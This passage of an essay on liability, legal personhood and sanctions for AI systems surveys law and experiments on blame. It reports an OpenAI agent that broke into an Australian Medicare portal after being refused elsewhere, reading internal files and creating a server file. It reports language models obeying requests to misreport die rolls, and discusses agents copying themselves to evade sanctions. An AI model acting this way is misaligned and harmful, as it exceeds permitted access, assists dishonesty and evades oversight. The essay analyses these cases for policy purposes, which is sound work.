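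This calculation assumes strict liability. Under a negligence rule, the agent would pay only if it had skipped the precaution, so taking it would save the agent the whole $1,000. A bond above $200,000 would then be enough, but the court would have to find out whether the agent had taken the precaution.

Compulsory insurance for the full $1,000,000 might work better. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, a fair premium would be $20,000 without the precaution and $10,000 with it, so the agent would have a good reason to take it. But unless the insurer can check whether the agent took the precaution, it must charge the same premium either way, and the agent saves nothing by being careful.

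The bond could also make the firm behind the agent less careful. A firm with $100 million that has to pay for the harm itself saves $10,000 by spending $4,000 on the precaution. If the law treats the agent as a separate person and victims can collect only from the agent's bond, the same precaution saves the firm at most $500 in expected costs of refilling the bond.

This also assumes that the agent tries to keep its money. Engineers could train it to do so, and a fine would then change its behaviour, but the fine might only indicate which actions to avoid, as a low score does in training. One way to tell a loss from such a signal is to check whether the agent would pursue a false entry in its accounts as readily as real money. If it would, a fine would only lower a number it was trying to raise. A woman who has lost her savings, by contrast, is no better off with a false bank statement, even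 if she feels relieved until she finds out.

An agent might instead need the money for some further goal and check carefully that it was there. A fine would then take away something the agent was using, which is closer to a loss. But needing the money and checking for it wouldn't show that the money mattered to the agent the way a person's savings matter to her. Accounting software can check a balance against the bank's records and cancel a purchase when there isn't enough money, and few people think the shortfall matters to the software.

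### Electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution on civil law rules for robots. It asked the European Commission to consider several options, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, and making at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

More than 150 experts objected in an open letter in 2018, and in 2020 the Parliament said that giving AI systems legal personality was unnecessary. A common objection is that makers would use electronic persons to avoid liability, as the firm with $100 million could. Defenders can answer that lawmakers could require a large enough fund, and that courts sometimes make owners pay when they have abused a company's separate status. These are good answers, but they work by making people pay.

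A robot that pays compensation as an electronic person might neither lose anything by the payment nor receive any signal from it. Suppose a warehouse robot with a fixed program breaks a worker's arm, and the worker receives $30,000 from a fund in the robot's name. The robot would follow the same program afterwards as before. Whoever paid into the fund would lose the money and might change the program. It would be misleading to tell the worker that the robot had borne a loss, but the proposal could still be useful, since he needs the money and may not care whose name is on the account.

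### Ships and software

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society confers for practical reasons and can grant separately. It argues that we should stop asking what a person really is. New Zealand, for example, made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 without claiming that it was conscious. Under this approach, an AI system could be subject to sanctions without having the right to vote.

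Leibo and colleagues' hardest case is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it harms someone, there may be nobody to sue. Maritime law has long dealt with a similar problem, because shipowners are often abroad or hidden behind other companies. A court can arrest the ship itself and, if the owners don't come to defend it, sell the ship or its cargo to pay the claim. Leibo and colleagues suggest that courts could seize an agent's funds or "arrest" its software in the same way.

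They take another idea from Roman law. A slave owner could give a slave a separate fund, the *peculium*, to do business with, and the owner was liable only up to the value of the fund. A "digital peculium" would be money in escrow, or insurance, to cover harm an agent might cause. It would need to be large, for Shavell's reasons.

Neither the ship nor the slave is a close match for an AI agent. Arresting a ship often works because its owner wants it back, and the ship itself loses nothing. The slave could lose a great deal, since he could sometimes use his *peculium* to buy his freedom. If an AI agent's owner has died, nobody will come to court for it, and unless the agent has some purpose of its own for its money, it doesn't stand to lose anything as the slave did. The court could still use the agent's money to pay the victim.

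Leibo and colleagues cite an argument by Salib and Goldstein that AI systems without property have nothing to lose, whereas sanctions can deter systems with property rights, as they deter companies and people. Deterrence requires only that a system act as if it preferred more money to less. *A Pragmatic View* also describes other purposes for sanctions, such as satisfying people's wish for justice and removing a faulty system from use. Perhaps the most important is reform, in which the sanction serves as corrective feedback, much like the signals developers use to adjust a model in training.

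On this account, a fine can work as a signal whether or not it is also a loss. Whether it is a loss still affects what we may do, though Leibo and colleagues would probably say that the distinction makes no practical difference and should be dropped. If a fine is only a signal, the firm can correct the system directly instead of taking its money, and fining the system for something it didn't do does not wrong it. If the fine is a loss to someone, there has to be a fair hearing first.

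Software can also evade sanctions more easily than people can, because a person's fingerprints and relatives are hard to change. An agent could copy itself and obtain new credentials, as the owners of a failed company sometimes start another to escape its debts. Leibo and colleagues describe two ways to prevent this. One gives each agent a permanent identity, a registration that a court can cancel, and money that it forfeits for violations. The other defines an agent by its relationships, so that its supervisors and the other agents in its organisation may also face consequences. In both, the companies that provide the underlying models could refuse to serve an agent under sanction.

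Copying also makes it unclear what an AI system would lose by being shut down, as with the hospital's fifty copies of the tool. If an identical copy takes over the next morning, the system that was shut down would be worse off only if it cared about its own continuation.

A simpler solution would be to require every AI system to have a person or company that answers for it. Leibo and colleagues think this will often fail, because owners die, hide, or argue that they could not foresee what their agent would do. The last problem seems the easiest to solve, since a legislature can make owners pay for harm they couldn't foresee. Owners who die or hide are a real problem, and shutting down every ownerless agent could harm people who had come to depend on one. Leibo and colleagues' proposal is therefore more convincing for ownerless agents than for the tool in the clot case, which has a firm with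 a known address behind it.

### Convicting a machine

Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether criminal law should punish AI systems. They focus on cases where a system does something that would be a crime if a person did it, and no person is criminally responsible. They think that convicting the system could publicly condemn the harm and affirm that the victim mattered, and that developers might take more care if they stood to lose a valuable system.

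One objection is that a conviction requires a guilty mind. Abbott and Sarch reply that the law already ascribes intentions to companies through rules about their employees, and that legislators could create offences that require no intention. They also think a sufficiently sophisticated system might have something that plays the role of an intention, if it gathers information and adjusts its behaviour to bring about a result.

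Another objection, from Sparrow, is that we can punish only what can suffer. Abbott and Sarch answer with H. L. A. Hart's definition, which requires punishment to involve pain or other consequences *normally* considered unpleasant. Under this definition, a man who likes prison is still punished when a judge sends him there.

A man who likes prison can still be worse off in other ways, for example if he loses years with his children and comes to regret it. If a judge orders a company to delete a program, the fact that this would be terrible if done to a person doesn't show that it is bad for the program. A lesser sanction may work as a signal if the program can learn. A deleted program can't learn from its deletion, although other systems or their developers might.

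In the end, Abbott and Sarch do not recommend convicting machines. They think the costs would be considerable, partly because a system that could stand trial would need some form of legal personality and people might then claim further rights for it. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, together with wider civil liability. This seems right, since most of the benefits they describe come from the effects of a conviction on people, and there are less roundabout ways to influence a developer. (Many people may still want to see the machine punished.)

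### The law in December 2026

Krook (2026) explains in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that the law currently treats AI as software or property. An AI agent is not a legal person and cannot have a guilty mind, so it can't commit a crime in its own right. Krook considers changing this but finds it unsatisfying on practical grounds. He would instead hold users and developers liable, in some cases without proof of fault.

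The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, and so AI systems. It applies to products that firms put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules still cover earlier ones. A person who suffers injury, damage to property or loss of personal data because of a defect can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. When judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider how its ability to keep learning affects its safety. If a claimant shows that a defect or its connection to the harm is likely, but the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it.

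If the firm in the clot case had put its tool on the European market after that date, the widow could argue that the tool was defective because it estimated the risk of a clot without asking about travel. The doctor's carelessness would not reduce what the firm owed her. The firm might escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but that would be hard to argue about long flights.

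The EU has no matching law on fault. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove that someone's fault had led an AI system to cause harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it withdrew it later that year. Claims based on fault therefore still depend mainly on each member state's law.

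Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024. Utah's law also covers animals, plants and bodies of water, so a river there could not be given the legal personhood that the Whanganui River has in New Zealand. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems nonsentient, bar them from owning property and make people or companies responsible for any harm the systems cause. Under a law like that, an AI agent could not have a bond of its own, but a legislature could require its owner to set money aside for victims.

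A legislature cannot make an AI system incapable of feeling by declaring it so, or make it suffer by giving it a bank account. But these laws can prevent a firm from naming its software as the party that has to pay.

### The agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Its task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it got into the Medicare statistics website and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the agency in charge that a model had read parts of the website's internal program files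 and settings and had created a small test file on the server. The company said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records.

Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* reports that Australia's Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, said the OpenAI agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". He described the agent as one might describe a stubborn person, but his government complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), OpenAI says that its models "took actions we did not intend", which has the form of an excuse for the company itself.

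Albanese also blamed OpenAI for telling the government so late. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, writes that the company says it discovered the breach on 11 August, 54 days after it happened. It then took 30 days to send an email, which went to an inbox for tips from the public, and the agency's staff didn't see it until the following afternoon. Stone argues that OpenAI was responsible for telling the government once it knew, even though its makers hadn't intended what the agent did. This charge is easier to prove because, while there may be some doubt about whether anyone at OpenAI could have foreseen the break-in, the company knew about it for a month before sending the email.

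OpenAI also had to explain itself to the Australian parliament in October. There, it and its rival Anthropic said they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents, as Jose reports in *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Until then, reporting had been voluntary. The government's review also had to find out why the government's own systems had failed to detect the agent.

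OpenAI and the Australian government both bore costs. The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* says that OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day, ten times the imaginary agent's bond, to search its agents' records for this and other incidents. In Canberra, security analysts worked overnight to check the portal, and the government set up a taskforce.

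It is unclear whether OpenAI will be penalized. Some experts wanted it prosecuted, according to the title of Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). In November, a reporter asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, and he did not answer directly. HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*, an aggregator's rewrite of the news, says the company is not expected to face charges.

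The Australian government plans to introduce a bill in 2027. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government has accepted 18 recommendations, including one to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit this offence if a model it was responsible for developing did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Prosecutors would not have to show that the model intended anything. This is close to the kind of reform Abbott and Sarch prefer.

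Heavier penalties could discourage companies from reporting their own breaches, because Shavell's reasoning also applies to a company that expects to escape detection. If a breach has only a 50% chance of being discovered, the fine for it deters half as much. In this case the Australian government learned of the breach from OpenAI itself, and a company facing a large fine might have been tempted to keep quiet. A duty to report reduces that temptation only if the company expects to lose more by staying silent than by reporting. According to HeadTopics, companies that report promptly are expected to get some protection from penalties, which would help.

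None of these measures is aimed at the agent. OpenAI could train the agent's successors to stop when a website refuses them access, which might protect other portals. But it would be odd for the company to tell the analysts in Canberra that this training had punished the agent for their lost night's sleep.

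## How people assign blame and act when they decide with machines

In surveys and experiments, many people will blame a machine and some want it punished, although people on average doubt that punishing it would do any good. Working with a machine can also change how people behave.

### Blaming an adviser

One survey resembles the clot case in that a machine advises and a person decides. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, used records of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, where a program called COMPAS had estimated each defendant's risk of reoffending. In the survey, 200 Americans each read about eight defendants. A human adviser advised the judge on bail in four cases and an AI program did so in the other four, and the judge always followed the advice. The participants then rated their agreement with statements about the adviser,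 such as that it should be blamed for violating the defendant's rights, from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). Another 194 people rated a human judge or an AI program that made the decision itself.

Both groups blamed the program about as much as the human, but they didn't blame either much. Blame and the duty to compensate victims got the lowest ratings of the eight kinds of responsibility in the survey. If people think nobody is much to blame for a bail decision, their ratings have little room to differ. Each person also rated both humans and programs, and may have tried to be consistent.

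Participants did distinguish humans from programs in other ways. They were more willing to say that a human had the task of protecting the defendant's rights, and the authority, skill and obligation to do it, though some of these differences were only about 0.2 points on the seven-point scale. They also praised human judges more for good decisions than programs that decided alone, even though a program could get as much blame as a person for a bad one.

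People agreed most with the statement that the adviser or decision-maker should justify what it had done, and they demanded this of programs almost as much as of humans. This demand for answerability doesn't show that a program can meet it.

Lima and colleagues explain the similar blame with a psychological theory that people first ask who caused a harm, and only then consider that person's state of mind. The program's advice seemed to contribute as much to the harm as the human's, so people blamed the program as much. On this theory, people should blame software that acts for itself more than software that only produces text. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) offers some support for the causal part of this prediction. Its participants considered a language model separately from the part of the system that lets it act, and judged the acting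 part to be more of a cause.

Participants who judge American bail cases online may not be typical, but a survey of a representative sample in Germany had a similar result. *Perceived responsibility in AI-supported medicine* (Krügel, Ammeling and colleagues, 2024) asked 1,653 people about physicians who made a diagnosis with the help of either an AI system or a human colleague. It also found that people tend to attribute moral responsibility to the AI. At least among the general public, then, it would not be unusual to say that a doctor and an AI tool share responsibility for a diagnosis.

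### A robot that pollutes the water

Stuart and Kneer (2021) found a difference in blame in *Guilty Artificial Minds*. They gave 513 Americans one of twelve versions of a story in which Jarvis uses a new fertiliser on a potato farm and pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis is a human employee, a company, or a robot "who can take his own decisions". In half of the versions, Jarvis knows about the pollution. Either a dry season then leaves many people seriously ill, or heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody is harmed.

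Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution mattered most. Participants blamed the company about as much as the human, but when people fell ill they blamed the robot less than either. Surprisingly, they also blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. This last result needs to be replicated, because only about 43 people read each version. The difference was barely statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution (*p* = 0.047, which means that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in 21) and fell just short of significance when it did not (*p* = 0.078).

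Stuart and Kneer suggest that people who learn of a serious harm look for a human who is really responsible, and are then reluctant to let the robot take the blame. If nobody gets hurt, they have less reason to look. If this is right, the widow in the clot case might readily have blamed the tool for a near miss, but wanted to know which person was responsible once her husband had died. This pattern could also cause trouble if engineers used people's blame to train a machine, because people would criticize the machine least for its worst results.

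The experiment is also relevant to List's comparison between companies and AI systems, because its participants treated a company much like a person but treated the robot somewhat differently. List can reply that the participants were being inconsistent, and the experiment doesn't rule this out.

Participants were as willing to say that the robot knew about the pollution as they were to say that the human did. They also did not prefer the more cautious wording that the robot "had information" when it was offered. Stuart and Kneer regard this as a major finding, but the story had told participants that the robot knew, so their agreement may show only that they had read it properly.

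### Whether people think that machines decide

In both of these surveys, the researchers told participants that a machine had advised or decided. The sociologist Gabriel Abend and his colleagues ask a representative sample of the Swiss population whether AIs can make decisions at all. *Decision-Making, Artificial Intelligence and the Sociology of Futures* (Abend, Sold and Zimmermann), an interview about Abend's research, describes the survey's design but gives no findings. Respondents read about hiring at a firm, fact-checking at a newspaper or cancer diagnosis at a hospital. In the hospital scenario, "oncologist Claudia", "the AI Claudia" or "the AI P4-LGV" makes the diagnosis, which may turn out right or wrong.

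Varying the result is a clever way to test the view, which Grothe-Hammer takes from Luhmann, that a decision is something people attribute. Suppose respondents said that the AI had *decided* on a diagnosis when it was wrong, but only that it had *produced* one when it was right. Talk of machines deciding would then seem to be partly a way of finding someone to blame. If the result made no difference, people would more likely have a settled idea of what the machine does. (Schenk, Müller and Keiser (2024), in *Social Status and the Moral Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*, who work on the survey with Abend, take up the separate question of how far people accept AI morally.)

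### Wanting a punishment that would not work

Danaher predicted that people would want someone punished for the harm machines do, even if nobody deserved it. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people would want to punish the machine. The researchers surveyed 3,315 Americans, then repeated the survey with a demographically representative sample of 244 others. Each participant read about an offence in medicine or war. The offender was an AI program, a robot or a human, and either had a human supervisor or was completely autonomous.

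On a scale from 0 to 3, participants gave the machines an average of 1.42 for how much they should be punished and the humans 2.41. For awareness of what they were doing, the machines got 0.54 and the humans 1.92. Participants also rated what punishing a machine would achieve and whether machines should have what a legal penalty needs, this time from −2 to 2:

| Statement about machines | Average rating |
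|---|---|
| Punishment would satisfy the wish for retribution | −0.89 |
| Punishment would deter them from future offences | −0.75 |
| They could learn from their wrongful actions | 0.55 |
| They should be allowed to hold assets | −0.96 |
| They should have some physical independence | −0.55 |

Lima and colleagues conclude that people want to punish machines while believing that it would be ineffective and impractical. But the averages may hide disagreement between people. The punishment ratings for machines had a standard deviation of 1.28. With only four possible answers, ratings vary that much only if about 70% of people choose one of the two extremes. Roughly a third of the participants must have given the highest rating and a similar share the lowest, so most ratings were far from the average of 1.42.

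People who thought punishment would deter machines tended to want more of it (a correlation of 0.34, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), as did those who thought it would satisfy retribution (0.28). Both correlations are modest. Lima and colleagues report that most participants wanted some punishment even though they did not expect it to work, so the conflict also exists within individual people.

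People wanted to punish machines just as much whether or not they thought the machines could learn from their offences. This fits poorly with Leibo and colleagues' suggestion that sanctions on AI agents could work mainly as corrective feedback. Correction was the only benefit participants expected from punishment, but apparently it was not why they wanted it. Perhaps they wanted to declare publicly that the act was wrong, which is one of the benefits Abbott and Sarch describe. Participants may also have differed in what they took "punishing" a program to mean, since it could be anything from retraining it to destroying it.

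The comparison with humans is flawed because people who judged a machine first answered the questions about whether punishing it would work, while those who judged a human went straight to the story. Some people who had just said that punishing a machine was pointless may have asked for less punishment than they otherwise would.

### Sharing a choice with a computer

People find it easier to act selfishly when someone else has to agree. In an experiment by Dana and colleagues (2007), 26% of people chose to split money selfishly when they decided alone, and 65% did when the split went through only if a second person also chose it. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, asked whether replacing the second person with a computer would have the same effect.

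The experiment had 399 participants, mostly students, at the University of Jena in Germany. A participant could choose an equal split, which gave €10 to everyone in the group, or a selfish one, which gave €12 to the decision-maker and €2 to a recipient who had no say. Some participants decided alone. Others had a human partner, who would also get €12, and the selfish split took effect only if both chose it. A third group had a partner who received the money, but a computer made that partner's choice. The computer picked the selfish option as often as people had in earlier rounds, and the participants knew this.

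Before they learned the result, the decision-makers rated how responsible they felt for it, from 0 to 100. Those who decided alone felt about 14 points more responsible than those with a human partner. Those who shared the choice with a computer felt about 2 points less responsible than those who shared it with a human, a difference that could easily be chance. Sharing the choice with a computer therefore seems to have reduced people's sense of responsibility about as much as sharing it with a human did.

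Participants did feel about 19 points more responsible for their partner's payment when the computer was choosing. This may have little to do with computers, since a partner who had no choice could not look after his own interests and so depended partly on the participant.

Kirchkamp and Strobel found no clear differences in expected guilt or in choices between people who decided with a human partner, with a computer, or alone. Selfish choices were most common with a human partner and least common among people who decided alone, but these differences could be due to chance. With only about 60 decision-makers in each group, the experiment would probably have missed an effect on choices much smaller than 25 percentage points, so it is weak evidence that sharing a decision with a computer leaves conduct unchanged.

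The abstracts for this work also differ. Strobel and Kirchkamp (2017) reported a strong effect on perceived responsibility in the abstract of a conference version. The abstracts of the 2018 version and the published article, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019), report no effect, although the 2018 text describes the two differences in felt responsibility as statistically significant, so the detailed results are a better guide than the abstracts.

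People may also object to others who leave a choice to a machine. Kirchkamp and Strobel describe an experiment by Gogoll and Uhl (2016) in which participants had to hand over a decision that affected a third person. About 73% gave it to a human and 27% to a computer, although the computer behaved exactly as people had in an earlier game. Onlookers gave larger rewards to those who had chosen the human, whatever the outcome. The widow might likewise blame the doctor for consulting a tool at all, even if a colleague would have said the same thing.

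The machine in these experiments was a very simple program. Hüholt and Szech (2026) used a real donation to study how people delegate moral choices to AI. They modelled the situation on the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people by sacrificing one. They found that people's preferences about involving AI depended on their own part in the decision. If so, surveys of onlookers may be a poor guide to what doctors want when they have to decide.

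### Asking a machine to cheat

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence that machines change how people behave, in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. They started from the idea that many people avoid profitable lies because they don't want to see themselves as liars. A machine might make lying more comfortable if it lets them profit without stating the lie explicitly.

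In their first study, 597 Americans rolled a die ten times in private and earned one cent for each point they reported. An honest person would earn 35 cents on average, and someone who always reported a six would earn 60. Some participants reported their own rolls, and the others had to let a machine report for them in one of three ways:

- **Rules:** they told the machine what to report for each number on the die.
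- **Examples:** they chose one of three sets of past reports to train the machine, which were honest, sometimes inflated or always six.
- **Goals:** they set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

Of those who reported for themselves, 95% were honest. This fell to about 75% among people who instructed a machine with rules, 50% with examples and 15% with goals. In a second study, about 600 people could choose whether to use the machine or report for themselves. About half used it, and their honesty followed the same pattern. Köbis and colleagues had expected more people to use the machine when they could instruct it vaguely, but they did not, so people apparently weren't seeking out a vague machine in order to cheat.

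The figure of 15% probably exaggerates how dishonest people were. People in the goals group counted as honest only if they set the dial at its very end, and those who moved it one position towards profit counted as partial cheats. But the main findings were the same when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

Nobody in these two studies gave vague instructions to a human, so we can't tell from them whether people cheat more because they are dealing with a machine or because they can be vague. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a language model. By their own account, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that they asked the model to cheat more often than the human. Vagueness therefore seems to matter more than the machine.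 A sales manager can get the same comfort from telling her staff to hit the target and spare her the details.

People were less likely than the models to obey requests to cheat. Köbis and colleagues paid 975 people to carry out the instructions, and about half of those who received a request for full cheating refused and reported honestly, although this cost them money. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed such requests 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 did so 79% of the time. Adding a warning to the instructions often made little difference. The most effective warning explicitly forbade the model to misreport the rolls and came at the end of the user's message, but it is hard to write such a warning in advance for every kind of dishonesty. Köbis and colleagues got similar results in a further study, where people had to declare their earnings for a tax that went to the Red Cross.

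The models in these studies are now old, so we cannot infer from the percentages how current systems would respond. But if people ask for the same amount of cheating and machines refuse less often than clerks do, there will be more cheating. An organisation that replaces its clerks with machines may therefore lose a check on cheating without realising that the clerks provided one.

Something similar could happen in a hospital that wants fewer scans. A manager who had to write "tell doctors 3% when the estimate is 6%" would see that he was asking for a lie. If he only had to move a slider from "caution" towards "efficiency", he might get the same result without having to think of it as a lie.

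People do not necessarily behave worse towards someone who chooses to delegate to a machine. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants played games with partners whose decisions a language model sometimes made. They were about as generous and cooperative when the partner had chosen to use the model as when the model had taken over at random (0.53 and 0.55 on an index of such behaviour). This is consistent with the die-roll results, which concern the behaviour of the people who delegate.

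### From blame given to blame deserved

It could be a mistake to blame the machine even if every participant in these surveys had blamed it. Stuart and Kneer make this point about their own experiment. Surveys can show whom people blame and what makes them blame more or less, and they may help predict what a jury would do.

Some readers of Strawson think the practice of holding people responsible determines who is responsible. If they are right, philosophers cannot simply tell the public that it is blaming the wrong kind of thing, and a survey is one way to find out what the practice now includes. Stuart and Kneer make the related point that blameworthiness is often decided "in the court of public opinion". Even mistaken blame could acquire moral and legal significance if enough people shared it.

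A practice of assigning blame can be mistaken. In 1386 a court in Falaise, Normandy, had a pig executed for killing a child. The court followed a procedure, and the townspeople may well have approved, but the pig could not have known it was doing wrong.

A follower of Strawson has a good answer to this. People eventually stopped putting pigs on trial, and they could justify stopping with a distinction they already drew between beings from whom we can demand regard and beings we can only restrain. The practice of blaming therefore contains standards that people can use to correct it. This means a survey of first reactions can't show on its own what the practice supports. We also need to know whether people would still blame machines after applying those standards.

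The present evidence suggests that many people would not keep blaming a machine once they understood how it works. In the punishment survey, the same sample that wanted machines punished thought them barely aware of what they were doing, which is normally a reason to withdraw blame. A better survey would explain how the system works and then ask people again. It could also ask whether they would listen to the machine's excuses, or feel they had wronged it if they found that they had blamed it unfairly. If people still blamed the machine after all these questions, someone who accepts Strawson's view would have a much stronger case for calling it responsible. Véliz and Himma would still say that everyone who blamed it was mistaken, because the machine feels nothing.

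The surveys are useful to lawmakers. Lima and colleagues warn that if legal responsibility moves too far from ordinary people's understanding of it, the law may become unfamiliar to those it is supposed to guide. They also accept that the public has biases that the law should not adopt. For example, if jurors tend to blame a program as much as a human adviser, a firm's lawyers have a reason to focus on the program, and a judge may need to remind the jury who built it.

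The experiments on conduct are useful even without a theory of who deserves blame. People seem to behave better when they have to write explicit rules, so a hospital can require its managers to write them, whether or not a machine could ever be responsible.

In these experiments, feeling less responsible can be reasonable in one case and not in another. In the Jena experiment, the selfish split happened only if the partner or the computer also chose it, so a participant had some reason to feel less responsible for it. In the die-roll studies, the machine cheated only because of the participant's instruction. When Köbis and colleagues asked a separate group what a machine trained on each set of examples would do, the most common answers were correct, so few participants could plausibly claim not to have known. Participants who turned the dial to maximum profit never told the machine to lie,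 but they alone chose that setting.
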